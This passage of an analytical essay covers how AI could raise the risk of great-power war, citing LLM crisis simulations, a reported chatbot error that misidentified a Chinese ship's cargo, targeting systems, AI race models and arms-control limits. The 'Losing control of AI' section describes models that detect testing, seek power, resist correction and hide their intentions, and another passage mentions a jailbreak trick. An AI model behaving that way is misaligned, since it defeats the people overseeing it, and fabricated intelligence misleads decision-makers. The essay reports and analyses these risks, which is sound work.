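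These are good reasons to think that an open attack is unlikely in normal times, but they apply less well to sabotage. Mueller points out that some ways of attacking an AI project cost so little that they can be tempting even when they will probably fail. The victim might then retaliate. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is the most obvious place where such fears could add to an existing quarrel.

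### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons make the losses from a war far larger than the gains. If each side would lose 1,000 instead of 10, territory worth 100 is not worth fighting for, however confident either side is of winning. This holds only while both sides can retaliate after an attack, so they hide some of their missiles on submarines and mobile launchers. Some analysts fear that AI will find these missiles by combining data from many sensors. A state that expected to lose its missiles in an attack would have a reason to fire them first.

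In his Perry World House essay, Fearon argues that an attack to disarm a nuclear rival is very unlikely to work. The attacker would have to destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden bomb at nearly the same moment, which would take thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse together. For example, if a plan had 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9 percent of the time, the plan would succeed only 37 percent of the time. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent system could give its government a reliable estimate of the odds.

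The defender can respond too, by adding decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks or keeping bombers in the air. Fearon similarly expects a near-perfect missile defence to fail, because an enemy could smuggle bombs in or launch them from underwater. Concern about American missile defence has already contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. Fearon also points to North Korea, whose nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion even though its economy is tiny compared with those of its adversaries.

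This is a strong answer to the fear that AI will let one country disarm another. It is less reassuring about the period before the defender responds, and some of the responses are themselves dangerous. For example, a state worried about hacking could program its missiles before launch to need no further instructions, but it might then be unable to call them back. Fearon accepts that such measures bring new risks.

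Fearon also accepts that some danger remains in a crisis, when each side may fear that the other is about to strike. Rendall and colleagues make the same point. The danger exists even if AI doesn't make a first strike feasible, as long as nervous leaders believe that it might. Fearon proposes making retaliatory forces harder to destroy, which would give leaders less reason to believe this.

### Cheap drones and smaller wars

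If AI makes it harder to conquer territory, states could be less tempted to start wars. Fearon expects it to favour defenders on land, because attackers must cross open ground where drones can see and hit them. There is some evidence for this in Ukraine. Scharre told Rodriguez that troops there can't gather for an assault without drones spotting them, which helps keep the front lines static. At sea, Ukraine used drone boats costing a few tens of millions of dollars to sink or damage Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. The same weapons could threaten a fleet trying to invade Taiwan.

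But drones also helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and Fearon thinks that whoever first learns to use AI well may be able to seize limited amounts of territory. He worries that China could begin an attack on Taiwan by using AI to find and disable American forces in the region, which are already vulnerable to missiles. Defenders are therefore most likely to have the advantage once both sides have the technology and know how to use it. A race is most dangerous before then, when one side may think it has a temporary lead.

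Great powers might also be drawn into somebody else's war. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, cite a count of 61 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since the data began in 1946. They treat the risk as the product of four factors: how often smaller wars occur, how often great powers back opposite sides, how often those cases escalate, and how often diplomacy fails to calm them.

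By their count, no proxy war of this kind turned into a great-power war during the Cold War. They say this was partly because leaders had hours to decide and could restrain the forces they supported. AI could weaken both safeguards. As an invented example, suppose diplomats now defuse 98 of every 100 dangerous crises. If faster weapons cut that to 96, the number of wars would double from two to four.

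Kempkey and colleagues also expect smaller wars to speed up the arms race, because armies test AI weapons in them and others copy whatever works. They judge the direction of each effect but not its size, and they allow that AI could also help to manage crises.

### How many would die, and how likely is it?

The Second World War killed roughly 70 to 85 million people, including civilians. Another war between great powers could be far smaller. In 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, published the results of 24 war games of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The games excluded nuclear weapons, and in a typical one about 3,200 American troops died in three weeks of fighting.

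Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) modelled a nuclear war between the United States and Russia in which the explosions killed about 360 million people. Smoke from burning cities then blocked sunlight and ruined harvests, and more than 5 billion people starved within about two years. The famine estimate is less certain than the estimate of direct deaths because it depends on how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. In 2018, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory found that a war between India and Pakistan would cause much less cooling than earlier studies had predicted. Even without a famine, 360 million deaths would be several times the toll of the Second World War, so the fourth premise is the most secure.

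Forecasts of a major war vary widely. In a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 5 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of prediction, gave 1 percent. If the risk stayed at 5 percent every 20 years, it would be about 23 percent over a century. The Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, asked a broader question in a survey published in 2025, and about 40 percent of the strategists who replied expected a world war within ten years. That figure is the share of respondents who thought such a war more likely than not, rather than an estimate of its probability.

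We can't yet conclude from the long peace since 1945 that war has become less likely. Clauset (2018) calculated in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before statisticians could distinguish it from chance.

These forecasts cover war from every cause and don't isolate the part due to AI. If the chance of a nuclear disaster by 2045 is between 1 and 5 percent, and AI raises it by a fifth, AI adds between 0.2 and 1 percentage point. If the disaster killed 100 million people, that would mean 200,000 to 1 million expected deaths. The one-fifth increase is a guess, and the evidence on each mechanism is too thin to rule out a much larger effect or a small reduction in risk. Only the change due to AI belongs in a comparison with surveillance and lost skills, because the rest of the risk would exist without AI.

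## How AI behaves in military crises

A leader with only minutes to respond to an attack depends on the advice and information at hand, some of which may now come from an AI model. The model could make escalation more likely by recommending force too readily or by supplying false information that makes force look necessary. Researchers have tested models' recommendations in simulated crises, while the evidence about false information comes mostly from real events.

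### Simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which one language model controlled all eight countries in an invented world. Each simulation lasted 14 turns, and each turn a country could choose from 27 kinds of action, from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, starting from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five escalated at times, in ways that were hard to predict, and tended to get into arms races. Nuclear strikes were rare, and the model most prone to them was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which gave as one of its reasons "We have it! Let's use it." No people played, so the study can't show whether human leaders would have been more restrained.

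In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues (2024) had 214 national-security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, then gave language models the same decisions. The experts and the models broadly agreed, but they differed on individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive. How aggressive they were depended on the model and on whether it chose directly or first simulated a discussion among the players. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' choices, which is worrying for anyone who wants a model to predict how a particular enemy will react.

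Those models are now several generations old. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three models released in 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. They played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the software occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and told only that model about the replacement.

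Each model took part 14 times, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. The table shows how many times it reached each level of violence.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike, or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because simulated accidents escalated choices that were already extreme, one of which was an expanded nuclear campaign. A real accident would also be most dangerous in a crisis that had already escalated that far.

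GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under deadlines. In open-ended games, it seldom used tactical nuclear weapons and lost every time. When the scenario set a time limit, it used them in every game and won three-quarters of the time. Its earlier restraint also misled its opponents. In two games, GPT-5.2 destroyed Gemini just after Gemini had cited GPT-5.2's habit of backing down.

The models could choose from 30 options, eight of which gave something up, from a minimal concession to surrender. No model chose any of the eight, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting position, which made up about 7 percent of choices. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply.

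Payne calls the rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, since no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But most real crises never come close to the situations in his games, so war games with human players are a fairer comparison. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Reid Pauly (2018) studied American games from 1958 to 1972 and found that the officials and officers who played were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. The contrast suggests that the models are more willing to use them than people are, but we can't tell how much more, because the scenarios were different.

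### Do the simulations mislead?

A model may just be playing to win. Payne's game scored territory and always produced a winner, usually by a knockout, so there was little to gain from a concession that would have saved lives in a real crisis. But human players also know they are in a game, and Lamparth and colleagues still found differences between people and models in the same artificial situation. A military planning system might also receive exercises and real crises in much the same form, as text on a screen, and nobody could safely assume it would be more careful with the real ones.

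The wording of the instructions also affects how models behave. Payne described one of his two states as having a risk-tolerant leader. He also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he couldn't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effects of other details in those scenarios. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the game that Rivera and colleagues had designed, with two simple changes that any user could make. Escalation fell substantially, and they concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature.

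Careful users can benefit from this, because a few words can make a model more cautious. But other wording can presumably make it more aggressive, and an officer who sets a deadline or describes the enemy as desperate may not realise that this affects the advice. This sensitivity to wording also makes models hard to certify as safe, since a tester who ran only the open-ended games would have found GPT-5.2 reassuringly cautious.

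No state is known to let a language model decide on its own whether to go to war, and this limits these results more than any other objection. A commander could reject every violent recommendation in Payne's games. Daryl Kimball replies, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), that a person who makes the final decision may still be choosing from a list of options that an algorithm wrote. Under pressure, a commander may not think of options missing from the list, and if Payne's models wrote it, those might well be the concessions.

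The simulations are therefore a reason to worry about AI advice, but we can't use them to estimate the probability of war. That probability depends on how often leaders follow the advice, which games between models can't measure.

### The Chinese ship

In September 2026 CNN reported a case in which AI seems to have influenced a military operation without having any authority over it. According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), an intelligence report circulated through the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. It warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

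Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarised CNN's reporting, based on four people familiar with the episode. An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, whose familiar format apparently made the mistake look like ordinary professional work.

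The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of the sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air. Officials then looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's error and called off the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. Feng (2026) noted in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* that CNN also could not find out whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

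No official has confirmed this account on the record. The Pentagon did not answer CNN, and Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). A defence official told a Spanish news agency that the department was committed to rigorously checking all intelligence, but neither confirmed nor denied the story, declining to discuss specific reports or alleged plans (*EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia*, 2026). President Trump barred CNN and two other outlets from the White House on the day the story appeared, accusing them of fake news, but did not say whether it was a reason for the ban.

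Other news organisations repeat CNN's reporting without independently confirming it. Europa Press reported that China's government had not commented by the following day. Two days after the story broke, the state-run Global Times published Feng's article, in which Chinese analysts used the episode to argue for cooperation with the United States on AI safety. The basic story is plausible, since four sources described it to CNN and the Pentagon had a chance to deny it. Fewer sources described details such as how close the boarding party came.

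Biddle (2026) went further than CNN, arguing in the Intercept article *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the episode could have led to human extinction and that the technology industry was ignoring it while worrying about imaginary disasters. For extinction to happen, the crew or the Chinese navy would have had to resist, or Beijing to retaliate, and then leaders on both sides would have had to keep escalating until they used nuclear weapons.

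In a similar incident in 1993, the United States accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed it for weeks, but inspectors who searched it in Saudi Arabia found none of the chemicals. China protested angrily, but nobody fought. American intelligence made this mistake without a chatbot, so the 2026 error doesn't by itself show that AI makes such mistakes more common. But the situation in 2026 was more dangerous. China is far stronger than it was in 1993, and it had agreed to the search of the *Yinhe*, whereas in 2026 American forces were preparing an armed boarding in the middle of a war.

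On the public evidence, a chatbot's error nearly caused a serious confrontation between two nuclear powers, but saying it "almost started a war" is too strong. People prevented the confrontation by checking the original intelligence, though they might not catch the next error. Schuler relays CNN's finding that American military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying AI output.

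### The 1983 false alarm

In the best-known case of a person catching a machine's error in a nuclear crisis, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov disbelieved a computer warning. He was on duty in a bunker near Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983 when satellites signalled the launch of an American missile, followed by four more. Relations were already tense because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov had only minutes to decide, and he told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected off high clouds had triggered the false alarm.

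Petrov gave his reasons to David Hoffman of *The Washington Post* in 1999. He thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew the warning system was new and had flaws. Ground radar had not confirmed an attack. He also described "a funny feeling in my gut", and was never certain he was right.

His reasoning was sound, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that on any given night the chance of an American attack was 1 in 100,000 and the chance of a false alarm was 1 in 1,000. Even if the satellites never missed a real attack, only about 1 alarm in 100 would be genuine. Now suppose that only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. The chance that the alarm was genuine then falls to about 1 in 5,000. An officer who knew only that the computer had rated the warning highly reliable would not have seen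 how unlikely a real attack was.

Like Petrov, a current language model would probably point out that five missiles make an odd first strike, but this would be weak evidence of good judgement because its training text probably includes many accounts of his decision. Petrov's more distinctive contribution was to doubt the warning system itself. He knew about its faults from sources other than the satellites, and he was willing to take the blame if he was wrong. A second AI model could provide a similar check only if it had different information and didn't share the first model's weaknesses.

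Fear may have mattered as well. Payne has argued in earlier work that machines lack the bodily, emotional side of human judgement about war, for better and for worse. Dread of killing millions could make an officer hesitate when a machine would not, but fear could also make an officer believe a false alarm.

Petrov's good decision is a single case, so it can't show how often officers would decide well. Another officer might have passed the warning on, as Petrov's instructions required. Even then, war might not have followed, because an officer in that post couldn't order a launch and his superiors might have waited for radar to confirm the warning.

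Petrov knew that his warning came from a new and unreliable machine. The people who received the report about the Chinese ship had less reason to be suspicious, because they saw a normal intelligence document from an analyst. But they had more time than Petrov and could check the original intelligence. A false warning in the same polished form would be much harder to recognize with only ten minutes to respond.

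### Choosing targets in Gaza and Iran

Armies already use AI to propose targets, and some error rates are available. In 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, a system that scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects. They also said that a check of a sample had found it right about 90 percent of the time, and that officers sometimes spent only 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. If the sample's error rate held for everyone marked, the system wrongly marked up to about 3,700 people. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database that analysts used to cross-check other intelligence.

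Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, against about 60 percent for Maven, an American system that finds objects in satellite and drone images. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in snow. Current systems may do much better, but even in 2024 Maven's appeal was its speed. Researchers at Georgetown University found that it let about 20 people match the output of a targeting cell that had needed some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

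In the 2026 war with Iran, the US military used AI to select thousands of targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. An American missile hit an Iranian elementary school and killed more than 150 people, and many critics immediately suspected AI. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign blamed human error. The Decoder attributes the failure to a missed note that had identified one of the targets as a school.

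AI can still contribute to failures blamed on people, because it can increase the number of targets faster than an army can train people to check them. Ten analysts with ten hours each to check 100 targets can spend an hour on each target, but only six minutes if AI proposes 1,000. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

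A more accurate system can still make more mistakes in total if an army uses it to strike more often. An error rate of 2 percent over 100 strikes means two mistakes, while 0.5 percent over 2,000 strikes means ten. Most such mistakes would harm civilians in a war already under way, but some could draw another power into the war. In 1999 American planners got the location of a Yugoslav arms agency wrong, and their bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. China accepted compensation, and the crisis passed without fighting.

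## Why rivals cut safety work, and whether arms control can stop them

Competition can lead rivals to cut safety testing, because testing takes time and the side that spends less time on it may finish first. This can happen even though an army has no use for a chatbot that misidentifies a ship's cargo, nor a company for a model it can't control. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out how much safety rivals would give up if each did what was best for itself.

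### A model of the race

In one model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner at 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

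Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it puts on a rival's success depends on its enmity toward rivals, which runs from 0 to 1. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5 percent of the time and its AI works in 90 percent of those cases, so its expected payoff rises to about 0.54. Its rival's falls to about 0.41, which gives the rival a reason to cut safety too.

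The two teams keep undercutting each other until both reach a safety level of 0.5, where each has a payoff of 0.25. If one team cut further to 0.4, its payoff would fall to 0.24, because the extra wins would no longer make up for the extra disasters. Safety levels of 0.5 are therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither team can do better by changing its level alone. The chance of disaster is now 50 percent, and both teams are worse off than if they had both stayed safe.

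The table applies the model's formulas to other cases, again with capabilities between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Enmity raises the risk because it makes losing more painful. But with an enmity of 0.5, two uninformed teams at complete safety each expect a payoff of 0.75. A team that cut its safety from 1 to 0.9 would expect 0.74, so neither cuts.

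Adding teams usually raises the risk too. A team's own carelessness hurts it only if it wins, and it wins a fifth of the time with five teams, compared with half the time with two. But a small cut in safety still improves its chance of winning by just as much. The exception is a race in which capability matters far more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team seldom beats many others.

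Information can also raise the risk. If every team knows the others' capabilities and enmity is 1, the leader sets its safety level only as high as its lead in capability, because the second team could overtake a more cautious leader by dropping all precautions. With two teams, that lead averages one third, so the leader's safety level also averages one third and the chance of disaster is two-thirds.

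This result is a problem for arms control, which usually depends on openness, but the model leaves out two things that a treaty with inspections would add. Teams in the model learn only about each other's capabilities. They can't make promises about safety or check whether rivals have kept them.

The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that every precaution slows a team down and that only the first AI matters. Real rivals would cut less safety work if testing also uncovered faults that would have delayed them, or if customers refused to buy unsafe systems. Later models make similar simplifications. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which studies what it calls the "suicide region", assumes two identical players and a rate of progress in safety that neither can change. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes this region as one where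 Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but fear even more that the other will get it first.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some evidence about how people behave in such a race. Volunteers played in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but it increased the player's risk of a setback at the end. Neither raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent nor players' general willingness to take risks made a significant difference to how often they chose the unsafe option.

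The 338 players in the main analysis responded more to each other. They were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so, and players who were behind took more risks than those who were ahead. The researchers had not planned this part of the analysis in advance, and the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of it. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. Still, the finding about opponents fits the model, in which each team cuts safety because the other has.

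### Losing control of AI

Rendall and colleagues think the worst outcome of a race to superintelligence would be that people lose control of the AI, so nobody wins. Their argument begins with the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI pursue the goals its designers intend. Training rewards a model's behaviour but reveals little about the goals behind it, because many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. Models can also often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently as a result.

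A superintelligent system with the wrong goal could harm people without hating them. Nearly any goal is easier to achieve if the system has more resources and stays switched on. The system would therefore have reason to gather power, resist correction and hide its intentions until it was strong enough to succeed.

A race makes this more likely because an unsafe system is quicker and easier to build than a safe one. In *Against racing to AGI*, two of the same researchers, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before it is replaced. Much of their work consists of tests that show when a system is too dangerous to release, and these are little use to a developer who can't stop without falling behind.

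Rendall and colleagues add that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose five governments each assess a dangerous system, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one releases it.

One reply is that safety research needs powerful models, both to study and to use as assistants, so slowing AI progress would also slow safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this could be true of technical research. But some protection has to come from laws, treaties and public debate, which AI can't speed up as much. Racing also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder.

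The argument is strong on how a race changes the risk and weaker on how large the risk is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. An AI that seeks power might still fail to get it, so the survey doesn't give a probability of catastrophe. Companies also compete with each other, so developers could lose control of AI without any military rivalry. Only the risk that the arms race adds should count against it.

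### The case for racing

People who favour racing often accept these dangers but think that holding back would be worse, because a less careful or more oppressive rival would win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum break the case into four assumptions:

1. Developers can soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the best people at every kind of mental work.
2. Whoever controls it first will have a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for enough superiority to dominate the world.
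3. It matters enormously who that is.
4. Somebody else is racing or soon will be.

*Counter considerations on AI arms races* also starts with the decisive advantage. Without that advantage, the case for racing is much weaker, because a country that came second would lose some money and influence but could still catch up.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in 2024. In "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argued that only American leadership offered a realistic path to an agreement that would stop superintelligence from spreading. He also argued that a comfortable lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and use some of that lead to work on safety.

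The AI company Anthropic makes a related argument in *2028* (2026), though it warns that calling the competition a "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line. It wants democracies to be 12 to 24 months ahead of China by 2028, and fears that China's government would otherwise use the best models for repression and military advantage. It also argues that Chinese developers are less careful. As of 2025, only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. In an American government test that used a common trick to get round safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

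Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in the policies it recommends. But it also concedes that a close race between the two countries would put more pressure on companies to release models without prudent testing, and might make governments hesitate to regulate them.

Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports the case for a large lead. When capabilities are public, a leader that is 0.6 ahead can maintain twice as much safety as one that is 0.3 ahead. A real leader would still have to choose to use its lead for safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is aligned. They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator take power in the United States.

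A lead may not last, either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security on which only the highest level protects against a determined effort by a leading state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, so a rival could steal the leader's model. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* questions the value of winning by a year or two if everyone else then catches up. To keep its advantage, the winner would have to stop its rivals by force or threats, which would bring back the danger of war.

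How the lead is gained also matters. Anthropic's main proposals are to tighten controls on exports of advanced chips and to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. These measures slow the rival down, so they don't by themselves reduce the time for safety research. But they might increase enmity, which raises the risk in the model.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is in nobody's interest, and illustrate this with payoffs for two countries. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 3, and one that holds back alone gets 0. But with these payoffs, a country never does worse by racing. It gets 3 either way if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races.

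Their conclusion therefore depends on two further claims, that cooperation has benefits of its own and that one country's racing makes the other more likely to race. Both claims are plausible. If cooperation raised the payoff for holding back together from 3 to 4, a country should hold back whenever it thought its rival more likely than not to do the same. The exact threshold means little, since they intend only the order of the payoffs to matter. But with the higher payoff, each country's best choice would depend on how far it could trust the other to hold back.

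Whether racing makes sense also depends on how bad each outcome would be. If losing control of AI would be twice as bad as a rival's victory, racing makes sense only if it lowers the chance of that victory by more than two percentage points for each point it adds to the chance of losing control. Nobody has good estimates of either change. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* grants that someone could make a rather "sloppy" argument for racing if coordination were impossible, but says anyone who accepted it should deeply regret the race and look for a way out.

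### What governments have agreed

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not legally binding and provides for no inspections. It also covers only the decision itself, so a government could let AI judge whether an attack was under way and recommend a response, and still keep its word by having a person approve the launch.

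The two countries went further on communication when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), they agreed to hold an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) also reported the incident channel and the plan to speed up work on military crisis communications.

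These commitments require the two sides to talk, but not to limit any system. Xinhua's list doesn't define an incident or require either government to report one. The channel could still help: if American forces had boarded the Chinese ship because of a chatbot's error, a quick explanation might have prevented retaliation. But it works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

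Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work.

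Bessent also said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, which would cover a single drone choosing a target. But a rule about major operations would let that drone fire without further approval once a person had approved the campaign. "Involved" is vague too, since it could mean spending an hour studying the evidence or a few seconds pressing a button.

The same week, a much larger group of countries discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva, at a conference of the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reported that they could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. Most countries favoured binding rules, according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), but some that have the technology,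 including the United States and Russia, were reluctant. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blamed the outcome on those two countries' opposition.

The conference did agree to start developing rules. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that experts have two years to draft a text, and that governments had not decided whether it will be binding. For now, the decision commits them to further talks and bans no weapons, although the ordinary laws of war still apply. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block the result.

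The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, also from November 2026, covers AI in general. Six countries and ten companies signed it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signers included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States or China. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Each signer can decide when testing is appropriate, so the alerts are probably the more useful promise.

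None of these agreements requires any country to give up a weapon or admit inspectors. At present, a government that suspected its rival of cheating could rely only on its own intelligence agencies. The agreements may still help establish what countries expect of each other, and a later treaty could build on them.

### Why software is hard to inspect

Past treaties relied on physical measurements that experts on both sides could check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. A treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told the two apart without opening them by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, which had a different pattern for each missile.

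AI has no equivalent. An inspector could examine the billions of numbers that make up a model, but no accepted method can prove from them how the model will behave in a war. A state could also show inspectors one version and install another the next day. And states would have good reason to refuse access, because an enemy that had studied the software could look for ways to fool it.

Copies of AI software are also hard to count. A treaty can limit a country to 500 missiles because each takes months to build and has to be kept somewhere, but software takes minutes to copy, and one update could make thousands of remote-controlled drones autonomous overnight. Fujimoto and Benz add that private companies lead AI development, and that the technology may change while diplomats are still negotiating.

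Inspectors would therefore do better to check something harder to copy or hide. The best candidate is the supply of advanced chips, since only a few companies can make them. Inspectors could record who buys the chips and visit the buildings that house them. But an analysis that Anthropic cites expected Huawei, China's main supplier, to produce 4 percent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and China would have little reason to accept a limit that preserved such a gap.

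Large data centres are also hard to hide, because they need a lot of electricity and cooling. Inspectors could count the chips inside, though that wouldn't show whether the chips were running a shopping assistant or training a system to plan attacks. Counting chips would also become less useful as developers learned to train equally capable models with fewer of them. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today and the number halves every year, it will take about 3,100 in five years. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect developers to get better at spreading training across many small sites.

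Weapons in service are easier to count than the software that controls them. A treaty could limit the number or range of a country's armed drones, whatever software they use. It could also require a radio link that lets a commander call off an attack. Inspectors could confirm that the link existed, but not that the drone would wait for permission before firing.

Governments could also show each other how they test military AI without handing over the systems themselves, for example by exchanging test standards and accident records or inviting observers to a firing range. Fujimoto and Benz call such steps confidence-building measures, which aim at openness instead of fixed limits. They think it may be too early for AI arms control because governments are still deciding how they want to use the technology. Visits would provide weak evidence, since the host chooses what to show, but a state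 with nothing to show would at least attract suspicion.

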